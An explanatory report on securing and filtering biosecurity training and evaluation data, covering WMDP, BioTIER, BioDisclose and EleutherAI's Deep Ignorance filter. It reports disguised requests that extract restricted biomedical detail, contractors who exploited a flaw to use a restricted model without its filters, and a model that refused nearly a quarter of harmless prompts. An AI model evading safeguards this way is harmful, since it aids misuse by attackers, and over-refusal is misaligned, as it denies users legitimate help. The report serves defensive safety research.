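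The formula treats leaks as independent, but recipients may share a weakness, such as the same insecure storage service, that makes several leaks tend to happen together. For the same *p*, this makes at least one leak less likely, so the formula would overstate the risk. But it leaves out theft from the owner or the website that hosts the corpus, which careful vetting of recipients would not prevent.

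### What a gate still achieves, and for whom it is a burden

Even if a leak is likely eventually, restricting access can delay it. If each recipient has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the corpus in any given year, a group of 200 has an even chance of a leak within about eight months, and a group of 20 within about seven years. Seven years is long enough to matter if developers use the time to improve their safeguards, although better models will meanwhile make it easier to rebuild the corpus from scratch.

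A gate also gives the owner a record of which people and institutions have copies, so the owner knows whom to contact after a leak. If 200 recipients have identical files, the owner can't tell from the record who was responsible, but might be able to if each copy has a different hidden mark. People who have given their real names, employers and supervisors also have a reason to be careful. Unless the owner checks identities, this deters established scientists much more than someone who invents a name.

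The request form disadvantages some honest researchers. The project's instructions required anyone rerunning the biology unlearning to get the corpus through the form first, and a sceptic who wants to repeat the attack by O'Brien and colleagues needs it too. Independent researchers could apply to SecureBio, but they couldn't know whether entering "N/A" would count against them. Others may work under a pseudonym or be unwilling to give a foreign organisation a list of their colleagues. Li and colleagues themselves had objected that private benchmarks limit scientific inquiry.

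A simple request form was probably reasonable for a collection of published papers whose eventual leak would do limited harm. It would have been a poor way to protect the 122 sensitive questions, which the team was right to keep private. If a leak would be unacceptable, the owner should not give copies to hundreds of people, however good the form is.

### How other teams released their data

Many AI researchers release hazardous test material without restricting access. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published 38,961 attempts by crowdworkers to make Anthropic's models behave badly, known as red-teaming. An appendix covers the pros and cons of releasing the data. They hoped that others would use it to understand successful attacks, build classifiers for harmful text and automate red-teaming, though automated red-teaming would also help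 attackers. But the 324 crowdworkers were not chosen for specialist knowledge, and the harms they found ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice. The dataset therefore reflected little of the expert selection that makes a weapons corpus worrying.

Open release is still normal in cybersecurity. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen public sets of prompts that ask AI models for malicious software, each containing 100 to 12,662 prompts. In May 2026, none had gated access, vetting of researchers or a policy for removing material on request. Most of the licences Young and Moody could confirm were permissive, and only one set, MOCHA, was limited to non-commercial use.

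They treat the lack of controls as a gap in the field's practice. The lack is easy to defend for simple prompts, because a request for malicious software contains no malicious software and almost anyone could write such a request. The case for some control is stronger where the makers add technical judgement. For example, ASTRA, another of the thirteen, has 1,995 prompts based on concrete attack techniques, each with an explanation of its harmful intent.

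*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) takes a more selective approach. It measures how much restricted biomedical detail five commercial AI systems reveal when a user disguises the request, for example as part of a dissertation. The researchers sent 480 prompts to each system and collected 2,400 responses. The share of responses that gave specific technical detail ranged from 9.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 64.0 per cent for Qwen 3.7 Max. In such a project the responses can be more hazardous than the prompts, because some contain details that the safeguards should have withheld.

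Zhu and colleagues release the benchmark for research only, and users must accept responsible-use terms to get the data. The release may also replace sensitive prompts and answers with redacted versions and keep the identifiers, grades and other harmless fields. Other researchers can then recompute the published rates without seeing dangerous text, though they can't check whether a redacted answer deserved its grade. Redaction would not work for a forget corpus, because people who train filters or test unlearning need the text itself.

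## BioTIER: experts who write dangerous questions, and how such material is kept secure

SecureBio, the organisation behind the WMDP request form, has since built a test whose questions it mostly keeps private. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 542 prompts, which check whether a language model refuses dangerous biology requests while still answering ordinary ones. Before writing them, the team had to decide which biological knowledge is too dangerous for a model to give to anyone. Developers of hazard filters have to make the same decision.

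### Three sets of prompts

Fifteen specialists in virology, microbiology, biosecurity or related fields, all with PhDs, wrote the prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and entered the test only if the reviewers agreed. The team used two of Google's language models to look for gaps in the approved prompts, and experts wrote more prompts to fill them.

The prompts fall into three sets, according to who should get an answer:

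| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, except vetted researchers who test safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

The catastrophic set covers the small part of biology that Marshall and colleagues think could contribute most to mass harm. "Dual-use research of concern" usually means legitimate research that someone could easily misuse. The harmless set includes 60 prompts on subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as the diplomatic history of biological weapons, to catch models that refuse anything that sounds alarming. Some of the dangerous prompts avoid alarming words and name no organism, so a blocklist would miss them and a model can't pass by reacting to vocabulary.

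The team tested 52 models from ten developers. The models refused between 5.6 and 96.4 per cent of the catastrophic and dual-use prompts, and no open-weight model refused even half. Most models answered over 98 per cent of the harmless prompts. The model that refused the largest share of dangerous prompts also refused almost a quarter of the harmless ones, mainly those close to the boundary.

### Why keep the catastrophic subjects out of training data

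Marshall and colleagues recommend that developers remove the catastrophic set's subject matter from pretraining data as well as teach models to refuse questions about it. A later change to a model's settings can't restore knowledge the model never learned. Their results show that refusal alone gives little protection. Someone refused by one model can try another, and the model that refused least answered 379 of the 398 prompts in the two restricted sets. Refusals also change after release. When the team retested four models in July 2026, weeks after the first test, one model's refusal rate on the restricted prompts had risen by 28 percentage points, and two others' had fallen by 12 and 15 points.

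Filtering, however, denies the knowledge to every user of the model, including biosecurity researchers, so the case for it depends on keeping the catastrophic set narrow. For the dual-use set, the team recommends controlled access instead, because a model without that knowledge could not provide it to verified scientists. They admit that controlled access is hard to do well, since people share credentials and an identity check does not establish someone's intentions.

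The test records only whether a response contains the substance the prompt asked for, and a wrong answer counts the same as a right one. It therefore does not measure how much a model's answers would help an attacker. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which language models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in virology-related laboratory work. However, many people in both groups failed to finish, which would have made an effect hard to detect, and the models seemed to help with some steps. Models have also improved so much since then that the trial is a poor guide to the marginal risk today.

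BioTIER can help a developer define what to filter, but it can't replace a labelled corpus, because it consists of prompts and a filter has to sort documents. SecureBio also does not allow companies to train on any part of its evaluations.

### What SecureBio publishes and withholds

The paper briefly describes every theme in the three sets and gives the number of prompts on each. It also lists the regulated organisms and toxins that the prompts mention and includes nine sample prompts, six of them from the restricted sets. Outsiders can therefore argue about where the team set its boundaries, though publishing the categories may also draw attention to hazards.

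Marshall and colleagues withheld the name of one catastrophic theme on which almost every model's safeguards failed. The four most cautious models answered between 50 and 83 per cent of the prompts on that theme, and most of the 52 models answered all of them. Developers need the name to fix the problem, but an attacker could use it to choose what to ask. Withholding it makes little difference to someone using a permissive model, which will answer nearly anything. It matters more for the most capable models with strong safeguards, because their answers are likely to be better.

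AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers can request the prompts, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. Marshall and colleagues require a track record in AI safety research from anyone who wants the data behind the paper, which is a stricter condition than the WMDP form set. SecureBio also keeps a separate group of prompts that it does not share with any outside organisation. If a model does much better on the shared prompts than on these, its developer has probably trained it on the shared ones.

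Testing weakens these restrictions. The team put all 542 prompts to each model ten times, and the company hosting a model received their full text unless the team ran that model on its own machines. As with BioDisclose, the responses are a bigger concern. The least cautious model produced 3,980 responses to the restricted prompts and answered about 94 per cent of the time. That is roughly 3,750 answers, some probably wrong, to questions that experts had selected because they were dangerous. Neither the paper nor SecureBio's published practices explain how the organisation stores these answers or when it deletes them.

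### Expert knowledge in one place

Two questions about a virus can be worded almost identically even when only one asks for a dangerous step. People without training in the field often cannot tell which, so developers need experts for at least the difficult cases. Experts also have to use judgement. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological research tasks, treats acceptable risk as a sliding scale that depends on human values and governance norms. Marshall and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their classifications are partly subjective.

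The BioTIER paper does not report how often reviewers disagreed. Requiring reviewers to agree may have removed some of the most ambiguous prompts. A filter must either keep or remove every document, including the ambiguous ones, so it would probably agree with experts less often on real text than on prompts that had passed such a review.

Few organisations have the necessary expertise, so the same ones do much of the work. One AI developer built its internal test of restricted biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, according to a company document quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). SecureBio also tests unreleased models for companies. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop biological threat evaluations for the European Commission, after a contract with the US government. Someone who broke into an organisation like this could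 steal more sensitive material than any one of its clients holds.

Mistakes can spread in the same way. Meta had cited BioTIER by June 2026, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026). If several developers use the scheme for their filters and it omits an important subject, all of their models may learn that subject. Marshall and colleagues recognise that uniform approaches could create shared blind spots, and propose regular revision and varied adversarial testing.

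Someone who wanted the experts' knowledge could also try to recruit or threaten them. The paper thanks its specialist writers without naming them, but seven of its nine named authors also worked on the prompts.

### Labelling instructions as a hazard

Annotators need written instructions to label text consistently. These define each category, give examples from both sides of the boundary and explain why each example belongs where it does. A forget corpus may contain thousands of papers, most of little use to an attacker, but the instructions summarize in a few pages why experts worry about the rest. This makes them an attention hazard, and they are hard to redact because annotators can't apply a rule they haven't seen.

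A grading rubric can be more dangerous than the question it accompanies, because a rubric that tests whether an answer is correct has to state what a correct answer contains. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote the questions and their detailed rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that has experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work.

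BioTIER has mostly avoided this problem because its graders do not judge accuracy. The team now plans to measure whether answers are accurate and usable, which would probably require an answer key. For its private evaluations, SecureBio already withholds solutions and other scoring information from the companies whose models it tests.

Labelling companies have let instructions become public through carelessness. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI, one of the organisers of WMDP, kept clients' project files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Strangers could also edit some of the files. Journalists at Business Insider reviewed 85 of the documents, which included at least seven confidential Google manuals. According to Futurism, the magazine Inc. also obtained safety guidelines from the labelling company Surge AI. Both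 cases involved general labelling work, not specialist biology, but a weapons expert's instructions can be put in a shared document just as easily.

### How organisations handle the material

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, proposed rules for sharing information about biological safety tests in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). It recommends publishing a test's general method and an example question with any hazardous detail removed. Trusted experts may see detailed methods and, in most cases, full accounts of how an attack might work. Private test datasets should go only to developers, evaluators and national security officials who need them for a decision, although a footnote allows wider sharing among trusted evaluators in some cases.

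Under the guidance, developers would also keep secret the specific training data that improves a model's biology scores, though it notes that they may still want to announce that they left out a subject such as virology. A company that followed the guidance closely could tell the public that it filters its data, and roughly what it filters out, while revealing little about the specific texts involved. The Forum calls its recommendations general and preliminary.

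SecureBio applies some similar rules to its own work. It redacts hazardous material from its public reports and states whether each omission materially affects its conclusions. To decide what is hazardous, it checks whether the material belongs in BioTIER's restricted sets, consults outsiders, or does both. It also puts distinctive sequences of characters, called canary strings, into its test files so that it can search for leaked copies. This works well for finding accidental leaks, but a thief can delete the strings.

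Export control law can also limit who sees the material, and SecureBio takes legal advice on it. American rules can treat showing controlled technical information to a foreign colleague as an export, even inside the United States, so a developer may have to consider annotators' nationality as well as their expertise.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest list of technical controls, which it proposes for pathogen data such as viral sequences and measurements of what they do. The controls become stricter over five levels, and most biological data would stay at the lowest level, which has no restrictions. For more sensitive data, the proposal includes tamper-resistant logs of who opened or changed a file, hidden marks that identify the source of a leak, and alerts when someone downloads an unusual amount of data or downloads data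 shortly before leaving a job.

Some of these measures would not suit labelled text. Download alerts work best for large datasets, but 542 prompts fit in an email, and an employee could photograph the most dangerous ones. Hidden marks have to survive editing, which is difficult in biological data and probably no easier in a short question that a thief can rephrase. Logs are more promising because they also deter honest staff from opening files out of curiosity.

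Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments for the most sensitive data. Approved users send their code to isolated computers that hold the data, and only checked results leave. Health researchers already work this way with patient records. A developer could train a hazard classifier in such an environment without giving its engineers copies of the corpus, though the finished classifier would still need protection. The arrangement would be awkward for testing a company's model, because either the tester must share the prompts or the company must share the model, and neither wants to.

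Organisations could also divide the work so that nobody sees the whole collection. SecureBio's published practices do not describe such a division among annotators, and having several people review each prompt makes it harder. If one writer and three reviewers handled each of BioTIER's 542 prompts, and 15 experts shared the work equally, each expert would see about 145 prompts, over a quarter of the total. With one reviewer per prompt, that share would fall to about 13 per cent, but mistakes would be more likely to get through.

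*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) proposes a more extreme division. Biologists who privately know of a particular threat would each train a "spotter" model to recognise it in transcripts of conversations with a new AI model. If a spotter found a match, the system would alert the biologist who trained that spotter. Nobody would need to keep a central list of threats, but each biologist would have to write down enough to train a spotter, and someone who stole the spotters could probe them to learn what they detect.

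Public documents contain much less about security than about test results. Neither the BioTIER paper nor SecureBio's published practices mention isolated machines, access logs or background checks for annotators. Some companies also disclose little about the tests themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Meta's report on Llama 4 mentioned expert-designed weapons evaluations but didn't disclose their methods or scope. An organisation may have good security that it doesn't describe, and details of a defence can help an intruder. But an organisation would reveal very little by stating that it logs access and deletes dangerous responses after a fixed period.

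Such statements could go in a reporting standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares companies' reports with STREAM, a checklist of the information outsiders need to assess chemical and biological tests.

### Contractors and insiders

A company can badly misjudge its own controls, as Anthropic did. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons content did not run on the platforms where people rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of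 flagged conversations, so no reviewer saw those conversations.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from tests of the models' safeguards, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 caught most of the misuse, and disguised dangerous requests would have been the hardest to catch. Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist.

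In April 2026 the company also learned that a few contractors at labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used models outside their assigned work, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which ran without its biological filters for about two weeks. SiliconANGLE (2026) described what may be the same episode. It reported that outsiders found the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI, and used the credentials of a contractor who evaluated Anthropic's models.

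These incidents exposed models, and The Next Web does not mention any theft of dangerous text, so they are only indirect evidence about the risk to a labelled corpus. They do show that vendors' vetting can be weak and that a company may not notice such an incident for months. An annotator would not need a software flaw to steal a corpus, because reading the text is part of the job.

### Labels from models instead of people

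Fewer people need to see dangerous text if models label it. In BioTIER, experts wrote the prompts and models graded the responses. Three small language models from different companies voted on whether each response contained what the prompt had asked for, and all three agreed about 96 per cent of the time. They could still have been wrong, since models may make the same mistakes. Their task was also easier than deciding whether a document is dangerous, because experts had already made that judgement about the prompt. OpenAI likewise used a model to grade its long-form questions, checked the grades against those of a trusted biosecurity expert, and adjusted the rubric accordingly.

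Using models would also spare annotators some unpleasant work. Futurism describes data labellers who are overworked, underpaid and exposed to hate speech and violent rhetoric. Those conditions are a serious problem in general content moderation, but they are weak evidence that reading technical biology harms specialists, because the material is seldom graphic.

Checking a model's labels still takes expert time, especially when dangerous documents are rare. In the earlier example of a million documents, the filter passes 989,110, of which 100 are dangerous. Experts reading passed documents at random would find about one dangerous document in every 9,900. Testing the filter on documents they have already marked as dangerous, and counting how many it catches, takes much less of their time. Developers therefore need some expert labels even if a model labels the rest.

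The labelling model also has to recognise the hazard. In BioTIER, most models answered every prompt on one unnamed theme that experts considered potentially catastrophic. Some may have recognised the danger and answered anyway, but a developer should not assume that a model will label such a subject as dangerous unless its instructions explain the experts' view.

If developers filter catastrophic subjects out of pretraining data, their new models may be worse at finding those subjects in the next round of data. They could keep an unfiltered model for labelling, but would have to guard it as carefully as the corpus. They could instead give a filtered model detailed instructions, but the instructions would have to supply the knowledge that the filter had removed.

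## Deep Ignorance: publishing a filter for biological threat knowledge

EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and releases open AI models, has published an unusually full account of a hazard filter, though it did not release everything. It built the filter with the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. O'Brien and colleagues first described the work in August 2025 and revised their paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

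### How the team built the filter

The team began with the WMDP biology forget corpus and a companion set of 66,360 papers on general biology, which served as harmless examples. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to search 15,231 papers from the forget corpus for scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. In a second pass, they kept only the terms that the model classified as relevant to biological risk on their own. They then dropped terms that were too common in general biology, keeping those with at least 40 per cent of their occurrences in papers from the forget corpus. The final blocklist had 6,178 terms. Experts influenced the list only through the choice of papers, since none of them selected individual terms.

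Any document with two or more of these terms went on to the next stage. According to O'Brien and colleagues, these documents made up 8.42 per cent of the 410 million web documents they used for pretraining and 9.36 per cent of the documents for annealing, a shorter final stage of training that used better text and more science.

The second stage was a hazard classifier based on ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text. The team trained it on 198,184 documents, including 67,517 examples of the target knowledge. About two-thirds of those examples were papers that a smaller Llama model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. A classifier trained only on scientific papers might have missed the same knowledge in another form. The classifier processed each document in chunks and flagged it if any chunk scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team set the threshold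 this low because it preferred removing harmless text to missing the target knowledge.

The team used the classifier less in the two main filtered models than this description suggests. For the "Strong Filter" model, it removed every document that the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. For the "Weak Filter" model, it filtered the pretraining data the same way and used the classifier only on the annealing data, removing 4.96 per cent of those documents.

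Running both stages on all the data would take 0.83 per cent as many computing operations as training the model, but the filtering run used about 18 per cent as many chip-hours. It occupied 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. Some of the chips may have been idle while ordinary processors searched for words, and a developer can use the filtered data to train many models.

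The team tested the models on WMDP biology questions, after removing those that other models could answer without seeing the question. The unfiltered model scored 43.0 per cent and the Weak Filter model 34.0 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On four tests of general ability, the Weak Filter model averaged slightly higher than the unfiltered model, at 57.9 per cent compared with 56.1.

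### What the team released

The paper and the Hugging Face collection that O'Brien and colleagues assembled make these items available:

| Item | Availability |
|---|---|
| Filtering and evaluation code | Public |
| Models | Public |
| Training data before filtering | Public |
| Instructions given to Llama to build the blocklist | Printed in the paper |
| Blocklist | 100 of 6,178 terms printed in the paper; full list not in the collection |
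| Classifier | Training settings printed in the paper; weights not in the collection |
| Training data after filtering | Not in the collection |
| Removed documents | Withheld |

According to EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the documentation page for the unfiltered model, there are 18 models in all. Most come with copies saved at many points in training, so researchers can see whether and when a model acquired a piece of knowledge.

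In the paper's risk statement, O'Brien and colleagues mention only one omission, the data they had filtered out, which they withheld "in an abundance of caution". They do not discuss the full blocklist or the classifier's weights there. Withholding the blocklist and weights gives limited protection, because someone with the WMDP corpus could make close substitutes by following the published method. The main obstacle is then the access procedure for the corpus, which was never strict.

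### What two versions of a dataset reveal

The removed documents are still public because the team released the unfiltered training data that contains them, but it did not disclose which documents they are. If it had also released the filtered data, anyone could have compared the two versions and listed every removed document. The same problem arises with image datasets when a developer publishes both the original and the cleaned version.

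For the Strong Filter, this comparison would produce a list of about 34.5 million pretraining documents. Most would probably be ordinary biology and medicine. When the team set the classifier's threshold to 0.5 instead of 0.0105, the filter removed only 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents, or about 3.9 million. The classifier rated roughly one in nine of the documents the blocklist caught as more likely than not to contain the target knowledge.

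Publishing several versions of the dataset, each filtered at a different threshold, would reveal more than publishing one. The documents missing from every version would be those that scored highest, so readers could use the versions to rank the removed text. Having all the versions would also help researchers, who could train new models on each and measure the effect of the threshold.

Keeping the unfiltered data private would not have avoided the problem, because most of it came from DCLM, a web collection that anyone can download and compare with a filtered copy. Any developer who filters a public dataset has the same problem. Small developers lose the most, because they could otherwise train on a filtered dataset without building a filter. A company that collects its own web data could publish a filtered version with less risk, though outsiders could still compare it with public copies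 of the same websites.

One experiment suggests how useful the removed documents would be to an attacker. The team fine-tuned models on the 80,000 removed annealing documents with the highest classifier scores, then did the same with an equal amount of text from the WMDP corpus. The WMDP papers raised the models' test scores noticeably more. On this evidence, the withheld text is less useful than the WMDP corpus, which researchers can get on request. However, the comparison favours the WMDP papers because the test questions came from them. O'Brien and colleagues also expect the gap would shrink if an attacker had all the removed text instead of a sample.

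### Would the case for openness cover dangerous text?

In a blog post about the project, O'Brien and colleagues say they could be fairly open because the proxy knowledge they filtered is "not unsafe in itself". In their paper, they add that they used only existing datasets or material derived from them, introduced no new attacks and released models weaker than other open-weight models.

The openness has clear scientific value. The models shared a design and training settings and differed only in their data or added safeguards, so other researchers can attribute differences between them to those changes. The team also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on deliberately false biology, and released those models even though it found no convincing benefit. Because it reported this result, other developers can avoid repeating the experiment. In the blog post, the team invites people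 to attack the models, which matters because there is no standard test of how well a model resists tampering.

None of the team's reasons would justify releasing the materials of a filter for truly dangerous text. The examples needed to build such a filter would themselves be unsafe. Experts might have to write or select new ones, in which case the developer could not say it had used only existing datasets. A leading company would also be filtering data for a model much stronger than its open-weight competitors.

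The argument has a weakness even for *Deep Ignorance*. "Proxy" describes only the papers that the WMDP team collected, but the filter removed whatever resembled them from hundreds of millions of web documents. Nobody has read all of those documents, and some may be more dangerous than the papers. This is a better reason for withholding the removed text than general caution, and it applies to any filter that searches a large part of the web, even if the developer knows that its training examples are harmless.

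Much of what the team published would nevertheless be safe to publish for a dangerous subject:

- The code mostly searches for words and runs a classifier, so it need not contain any biology.
- The shares of documents flagged and removed reveal almost nothing about their contents.
- Test results show how well the filter works, as long as the developer keeps the most sensitive questions private.

The blocklist is harder to judge. Llama drew the terms for *Deep Ignorance* from published papers, and the printed sample is mostly ordinary laboratory and medical vocabulary. If a developer used the same method on a collection of expert-written attack plans, the list would summarise what those plans have in common and could be a serious attention hazard.

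A ready-made classifier would also save other developers little computing. The whole filter took less than one per cent as many computing operations as training the language model, and about 70 per cent of the filter's operations went into making labels and rewritten examples and training the classifier. The larger saving would be in expert-labelled text, which the WMDP team had already supplied in this case.

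### Companies that filter without publishing a method

Before Deep Ignorance was published, several large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of them gave precise details of what they filtered, how they filtered it, how much they removed or how they measured success. Their blog post cites OpenAI's gpt-oss as an example of this lack of detail.

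Such a statement covers a wide range of filters, as the *Deep Ignorance* models demonstrate. EleutherAI lists results for two models whose data went through both stages throughout training, with different classifier thresholds. In one version of the test, the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives:

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Score on WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|
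| None | 0% | 36.3% |
| Blocklist and classifier, threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 29.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier, threshold 0.0105 | Not stated | 25.7% |

The stricter filter reduced the model's performance almost to chance, while the looser one left more than a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. A developer could truthfully say it had filtered its data after using either one, so someone who knows only that a filter was used can't tell which result to expect.

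The reported failure of filtering in gpt-oss therefore has several possible explanations. OpenAI's filter may have missed too much text or covered too narrow a subject. Later stages of training may have put some of the knowledge back. A large model may also be able to infer the removed knowledge from the biology that remains, in which case better filters would not help much. These explanations would lead other developers to different decisions, but outsiders do not have the information to choose between them. Outsiders also cannot check whether the filter removed medical knowledge or missed dangerous text in other languages. *Deep Ignorance* does not show how well filtering works in other languages either, because its web data was in English.

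Informal remarks from company staff don't supply the missing details. In response to one such account of filtering, O'Brien asked whether the company used a simple blocklist or several stages, how much related harmless knowledge its model lost, and whether the company tried to restore that knowledge with more training on safe text.

A company may have good reasons to withhold its examples and word lists, but fear of misuse doesn't explain withholding percentages and test scores. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies keep quiet about pretraining to protect themselves from competitors and copyright lawsuits. A detailed description of a filter could show competitors and potential plaintiffs where the training data came from. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies, and a company might prefer to cite information hazards because that sounds more respectable than fear of being sued.

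Companies can publish more. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that filtering reduced a model's accuracy on a test of harmful CBRN knowledge by 33 per cent, measured relative to chance, without harming its useful abilities. They published this result without releasing a weapons corpus. Such comparisons require training at least two models, which would be very expensive at full size but much cheaper with smaller models. The computing contract for all of EleutherAI's pretraining runs came to $476,000, a small sum for a leading AI company.

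### The unilateralist's curse

A company that keeps its blocklist private cannot prevent another developer from making and publishing a similar one. Bostrom and fellow philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this general problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and they disagree about whether it would do more good than harm. If each acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic person decides for all. The action therefore happens too often, even if everyone is careful and well-meaning.

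Suppose that publishing a certain list would be harmful, and five laboratories could each publish one like it. Each judges the question correctly 84 per cent of the time and mistakenly concludes that publication would be beneficial 16 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one publishes is:

1 − 0.84<sup>5</sup> ≈ 58%

If the laboratories instead voted and followed the majority, at least three would have to make the mistake. The probability of that is about 3 per cent, even though each laboratory is as likely to err as before.

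Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this situation give weight to what the others think. They can share their reasons before anyone acts, or agree to follow a vote. Someone who cannot consult the others can still reason that their choice matters only if everyone else has held back, and that this restraint is evidence against acting. A laboratory with an unpublished list should ask why nobody else has published one, although the others may not have thought of making one.

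The WMDP team used keywords to keep sensitive topics out of its set of harmless biology papers but, as *Deep Ignorance* notes, did not share the list. O'Brien and colleagues made their own list from the forget corpus and printed 100 of its terms. The two lists had different purposes, and the printed sample probably does little harm. But the WMDP team's decision to withhold its keywords did not limit what O'Brien and colleagues could publish about the same subject.

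O'Brien and colleagues came from EleutherAI, a government institute and a university. Involving several people gives some protection against one person's poor judgement, but less than five independent opinions would, because co-authors discuss the work with one another and all benefit from publishing it. People outside the project, such as the WMDP team or a biosecurity organisation, would be better placed to object.

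The curse would also apply in reverse if a group of companies shared a filter and each could veto its publication, because the most pessimistic company would then decide. With the same error rate, five companies would block a beneficial release 58 per cent of the time. Requiring everyone's consent therefore makes sense only where a wrongful release would be much worse than a wrongful refusal. That may be true of a corpus of dangerous text, but it seems unlikely to be true of a table of removal rates.

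### O'Brien's second thoughts

In autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work, wrote that he was somewhat worried that the paper had made filtering look too good, though he did not withdraw its results. The paper had covered the limits of filtering, but he thought it had emphasised what filtering could do when it should have stressed that filtering was not enough for open-weight models. He worried that companies were treating filtering as a complete solution. He also thought the results Moonshot reported for Kimi K3.1 Pro looked weak, and that news coverage of the company's filtering had obscured this.

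He singled out a footnote about attacks in which a model uses a search tool to find knowledge it lacks. In it, O'Brien and colleagues had argued that the model would probably add little, because a person could use the search tool directly. This claim about marginal risk took as its baseline a person working with the chatbots of mid-2025. By autumn 2026, O'Brien was using AI agents around the clock to run his experiments, and he found the agents a great help even though he could write the code himself. An agent that can find, read and apply a large literature may help an attacker far more than a search engine does.

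The documents that a filter removes become more useful as models get better at turning a set of papers into a plan. This weakens a common argument for releasing a blocklist or a record of removals, which is that a patient person could find the same documents by searching. That may be true when the developer makes the decision, but a release is permanent, so an estimate of its marginal risk has to allow for the models people will have in later years.

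O'Brien still saw benefits in open-weight models, particularly for independent safety researchers. He urged the models' developers to invest in ways to prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge after release or reasoning about it when someone supplies the text. He expected this to require new science, because aggressive filtering might work for a time but would fail as models improved.

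## Synthetic and harmless stand-ins for dangerous examples

The *Deep Ignorance* filter started from papers that the WMDP team had already collected. A developer who wants to filter more dangerous text may have no such collection and good reasons not to make one, since somebody would have to gather, label and guard it. Some researchers instead have language models write synthetic examples, which could be used to build a working filter against weapons knowledge. Others study filtering with proxy data, which are texts on a harmless subject such as medicine. Proxy data can't be used to build a weapons filter, but they let researchers compare methods and publish everything they used.

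### A forget corpus written by a language model

In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the team that made BioDisclose) generated forget corpora by giving GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, little more than the name of a subject, such as "biosecurity". The model divided the subject into subtopics, listed points about each for four levels of reader, from schoolchildren to doctoral students, and wrote textbook chapters on those points. The team kept the 20,000 longest sentences from 4,000 chapters.

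The intermediate steps were meant to vary the text. When the team left them out, the text became more repetitive, and unlearning worked less well in biology but no worse in cybersecurity.

For comparison, the team used the WMDP corpora and two cheap alternatives. In the keyword-made version, GPT-4o-mini simply listed key facts about the subject. In the other, it picked relevant passages out of two large public text collections. The team also tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter novels, for which it had the original text. It ran three unlearning methods on two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and gave each result a score:

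score = ½ × (percentage fall in accuracy on the unwanted subject) + ½ × (average percentage change on general tests)

A model that fell to guessing on the unwanted subject and lost nothing else would score about 32 in biology, 22 in cybersecurity and 33 on Harry Potter. The averages over the six combinations of model and method were:

| Forget corpus | Biology | Cybersecurity | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
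| WMDP corpus or original novels | 22.4 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| Synthetic textbook | 17.8 | 17.3 | 28.1 |
| Passages selected from public text | 14.5 | 7.4 | Not tested |
| Keyword-made facts | 8.7 | 14.1 | Not tested |

Zhu and colleagues call their synthetic corpora comparable to the expert-made ones. This is fair for cybersecurity, where the WMDP corpus has the lower average only because the model lost a third of its general ability in one of the six combinations. The claim is generous for biology, since the WMDP corpus did better in five of the six. With the RMU method on Llama 3, the WMDP papers cut accuracy on the biology questions from 71.0 to 27.8 per cent, while the synthetic textbook cut it only to 49.2 per cent. The keyword-made facts had no effect.

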